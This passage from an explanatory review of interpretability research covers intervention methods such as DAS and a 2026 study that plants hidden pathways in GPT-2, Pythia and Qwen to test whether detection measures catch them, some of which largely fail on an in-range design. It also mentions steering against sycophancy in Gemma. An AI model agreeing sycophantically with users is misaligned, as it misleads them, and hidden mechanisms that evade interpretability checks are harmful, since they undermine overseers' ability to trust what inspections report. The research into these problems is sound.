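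They also found the problem in three methods that researchers actually use: shifting states by a difference between averages, Boundless DAS, and replacing states with the output of a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary). In each case, the altered states differed from natural ones more than natural states differ from one another. Strong interventions, such as those in the AlterRep experiments, probably make this worse.

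Leaving the natural range is harmless if the change lies in directions that later computation doesn't use, like the first number in the small network. It is harmful, or "pernicious", if it activates a hidden pathway. It can also change behaviour that the experiment doesn't measure. For example, an intervention on "cold" might correctly remove "green" but also affect the model's answer to an unrelated question about Fiona.

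To reduce the risk that an intervention succeeds by an unnatural route, Grant and colleagues add a term to the DAS training objective that keeps altered states close to natural ones. In a seven-billion-parameter model, this reduced the divergence without making the swaps less accurate. They regard it as a first step because it reduces harmless divergence as well as harmful divergence.

Even if interventions stayed within the natural range, the map between a network's states and the variables of a causal model could cause a different problem. DAS uses a rotation, which is linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, then under reasonable assumptions it can match any network to any algorithm. Roughly, a flexible enough map could decode the premises of the Fiona argument, compute what should follow if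 she were not cold, and output a state that leads the network to that answer. The map would then be doing the reasoning itself, which is the same problem that can arise with a probe.

Requiring a linear map avoids this result, but only by assuming that the network encodes the relevant variables linearly. Without that assumption, Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance the map's complexity against its fit. Linear interventions can also still act through dormant pathways, since the misleading directions in GPT-2 were linear.

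### Planting hidden pathways

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful interventions worked by an unnatural route. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) therefore built such routes into GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They ran 1,405,500 interventions, some of them on unmodified models. In one task, the model had to choose "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", and in the other, "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

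Each planted unit measures activity along some direction u in a later layer and computes

a = max(0, u · x − b)

where x is the input to that layer's feed-forward block and b is slightly higher than the largest value of u · x for any prompt in the experiment. The unit is therefore silent on every real prompt and switches on only if an intervention pushes the activity past its normal range. About half the units in each model were meant to push toward one of the two answers. The rest pushed in random directions.

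In three of the four designs, an active pathway pushes at least one unit or neuron outside its natural range. In the fourth, called the "in-range" design, the pathway acts through 128 existing neurons and keeps each within its natural range, so only their combination is unusual.

Liu and Chen switched the planted units off to find out how an intervention had succeeded. If the answer changed back, the success had depended on the wrong mechanism. They then tested whether other measures could identify these cases without switching the units off.

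An obvious candidate for detecting wrong-mechanism successes is the distance between the altered state and the nearest natural ones. They scored it by AUROC, here the probability that a wrong-mechanism success lies farther away than a genuine one (chance is 0.5). On the pronoun task, two such distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46. At 0.21, the wrong-mechanism success was closer to the natural states than the genuine one 79% of the time. On the verb task, neither measure exceeded 0.62.

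Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the answer, while genuine successes often require larger changes. Geometry can also reverse the ranking. In the small network above, the genuine copy is 2.83 from the nearest natural state and the misleading one is 2.45, because most of the genuine copy's distance is harmless.

### A test of later computation

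Their own measure, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), looks at what happens after the intervention. They record the range of every later feed-forward neuron on real prompts with the same answer. They then repeat the intervention while keeping each neuron within its range and calculate

HPC = (logit difference lost) / (typical logit difference on real prompts)

An intervention might give a logit difference of 4 in favour of the new answer, falling to 1 when the neurons are restricted. If the typical difference is 3, HPC is (4 − 1)/3 = 1. Harmless divergence has an HPC of 0 because it doesn't affect later neurons.

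These are the AUROCs on the pronoun task. The right-hand column is for a variant of HPC that first replaces each layer's activity with a similar combination of natural activity:

| Model | Nearest-neighbour distance, all designs | HPC, three visible designs | HPC, in-range design | Variant, in-range design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.35–0.46 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.25–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
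| Pythia-6.9B | 0.35–0.44 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.21–0.32 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

HPC works well on the three visible designs, but all three have exactly the property it detects. In one, restricting the planted units to their natural range switches them off, which is almost how the researchers defined a wrong-mechanism success. They call this design a sanity check. The in-range design is the informative test, and HPC mostly fails it. The variant does better in the Pythia models, but no measure was reliable for Qwen on pronouns. HPC also restricts feed-forward neurons only at the last token, so it could miss a pathway that runs through attention or another token.

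### How often DAS uses the planted pathways

Liu and Chen also trained DAS on the modified models. This table shows the share of its successes in which planted pathways supplied more than half of the preference for the new answer, across the three visible designs:

| Model | Pronouns | Verbs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
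| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

DAS maximises the rate of correct answers, and on pronouns the planted pathways were usually the easiest way to raise it. With the in-range design, however, the share on pronouns was only 6% to 25%. On verbs, where the natural signal is strong, DAS made little use of the pathways in GPT-2 but more in the larger models.

A direction learned before the modification can also succeed by an unnatural route. When the researchers applied such directions at 0.2 to 4 times the strength of the normal swap, visible pathways dominated 31% to 77% of successes on pronouns. Here, an unnaturally strong intervention can activate a pathway that played no part in finding the direction.

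For pronouns in GPT-2, at least 98.5% of DAS's successes came from planted pathways. Adding a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers reduced that share to under 5%, while DAS's success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty didn't help when the researchers barred DAS from the directions that carry most of the natural signal. DAS then succeeded less often, and 92–100% of its successes still came from planted pathways.

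These high percentages don't measure how often DAS goes wrong in ordinary models, because the researchers made the pathways powerful enough that exceeding the natural range by one standard deviation changed the logit difference by about 3. The experiment shows that DAS can have a high success rate while relying on a mechanism the model never uses on the prompts in question.

### Unmodified models

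The results for the four unmodified models are much more reassuring. Liu and Chen checked more than 50,000 successful interventions in these models, this time including the task with Mary and John. They counted a success as suspicious if HPC was above 1, meaning that unnatural activity supplied more than a typical preference for the answer. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successes were suspicious for full swaps, shifts by a difference between averages, and ordinary DAS. In Qwen2.5-7B, none were suspicious in the main comparison.

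Restricted searches gave similar results in Pythia-6.9B. When the researchers excluded the direction DAS had originally found and the direction along which the hidden states vary most, DAS still succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples, depending on the task. None of these 2,232 successes was suspicious, so the natural signal probably extends beyond the excluded directions.

The exception was the same kind of restricted search in Qwen2.5-7B. On verbs, 49 of 154 successes (32%) were suspicious, and 47 of 155 (30%) were when the search excluded four main directions instead of one. On pronouns, the figures were 10 of 71 and 8 of 69. All the suspicious cases came from interventions at the last token in layer 20, where ordinary DAS produced 2 suspicious cases among 808 successes. Restricted DAS succeeded on 6% of the verb examples, so the suspicious cases make up about 2% of all its attempts on verbs.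 Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because later layers may compensate when neurons are restricted, which can distort HPC.

In a positive control using the models with planted pathways, the same threshold identified 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes for the visible designs but at most 2.6% for the in-range design. The low figures therefore make it unlikely that standard interventions often succeed by driving individual neurons outside their range, but they provide little evidence about whether interventions succeed through unusual combinations of normal activity.

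Liu and Chen's result also doesn't settle how common dormant pathways are inside feed-forward blocks, because they intervened on hidden states between layers, where *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* also predicts fewer problems. Both sides of the earlier dispute could accept the result.

### The same experiment on another GPU

An intervention that uses a natural route should still work when the experiment is repeated. For the three larger models, Liu and Chen ran every configuration with three random seeds, which changed the prompt split, the planted directions and the starting point for DAS. Average HPC scores on visible pathways usually changed by a few hundredths. Scores for distance and for in-range pathways varied more, but the main conclusions stayed the same.

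Changing the hardware had a larger effect in the one configuration they tested. They ran the same code with the same seed on two GPUs, using GPT-2 and the pronoun task:

| | Original GPU | Other GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong-mechanism successes | 246 of 1,024 | 66 of 853 |
| AUROC of HPC | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| AUROC of a measure from Grant and colleagues | 0.72 | 0.51 |

The measure in the bottom row takes the unnatural part of an altered state, adds it to ordinary states, and records how much the output changes. Its AUROC fell by 0.21, from moderately useful to chance. Small numerical differences between the GPUs had changed the directions that DAS and other steps of the procedure found, so the measures were classifying different interventions. When the researchers scored HPC on all interventions instead of only successful ones, it was almost perfect on both GPUs. Fixing the seed therefore doesn't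 guarantee the same result, though one configuration can't show how typical such shifts are.

### Different heads, edges and examples

The components that a search identifies can also depend on the sample of prompts. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) gave Pythia-410M 200-symbol sequences of Bs and Cs and measured how the proportions of the two symbols affected the model's preference between two unrelated words. They then searched for a small set of attention heads responsible for the effect.

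With all the Bs first, one head was enough. With the symbols alternating, the search chose three heads, and with all the Cs first, it used the maximum of twelve and still missed one of its targets. These sets were identical across seeds, but the prompts were identical too, so this doesn't show that the sets would be stable on new prompts. When the order was random, the search chose about seven heads, and the sets varied with the seed. Among three seeds, the lowest overlap (shared heads divided by distinct heads) was 5/9, equivalent to two sets of seven sharing five heads.

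Li and colleagues also selected each set of eight heads using one order and tested it on others. They replaced the heads' outputs with averages from prompts with the opposite proportions and scored how well this reproduced the effect. Scores ranged from −0.84 to 0.89, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than leaving the model alone. Changing the wording at the end of the prompt mattered much less. Some heads also matter outside these artificial prompts. On a task of judging which of two claims has more written reports supporting it, removing eight heads selected on symbols lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads.

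A steering vector can be more stable than the circuit behind it. Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSteer*, looked for features in successive layers of Gemma-2-2B that are active together and point in similar directions. They linked these features into a circuit, then averaged the features' directions in each layer to obtain steering vectors. The aim was to reduce toxic text or sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. They repeated the procedure with two samples of examples from the same pool:

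| | Toxicity | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between the circuits' links | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Cosine between the steering vectors | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The two samples also changed the model's behaviour by similar amounts. Saadatinia and colleagues explain that averaging many directions makes the vector insensitive to which links enter the circuit. This also means successful steering can't show which of the two circuits is right.

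Even the vectors were less stable when the researchers drew new contrasting examples from the same kind of text. For sycophancy, the new vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.45 with the original, and its effect fell from 0.070 to 0.014. Steering against sycophancy had no effect when the contrasting examples were ordinary prose, probably because the target examples were multiple-choice questions and the prose did not share that format.

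Results can also change when a model is retrained. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, trained a 51-million-parameter model from six seeds on simple stories and a task that required it to recall a code word. All six models learned the task, each with different attention heads. In one of them, removing four heads reduced accuracy from about 96% to 20%, while removing four random heads from the same layer had no effect. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so different head numbers alone don't imply different algorithms. The four networks in the bracket-sequence study are better evidence of different algorithms, because blocking the same link disabled verb agreement in only three of them.

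None of these tasks involves deduction, so we can't apply the percentages to experiments on logic. If a model has only a weak natural signal for an intermediate conclusion such as "cold", DAS may be more likely to find an unnatural route, as it was for pronouns in GPT-2. But deduction also allows a stricter test, in which researchers could train DAS only on arguments where "green" depends on "cold", then apply the learned subspace to arguments where "green" depends on "kind". A route that only pushes the model away from "green" would fail this test. Researchers could then repeat the search with new seeds, new examples and the premises in a different order.
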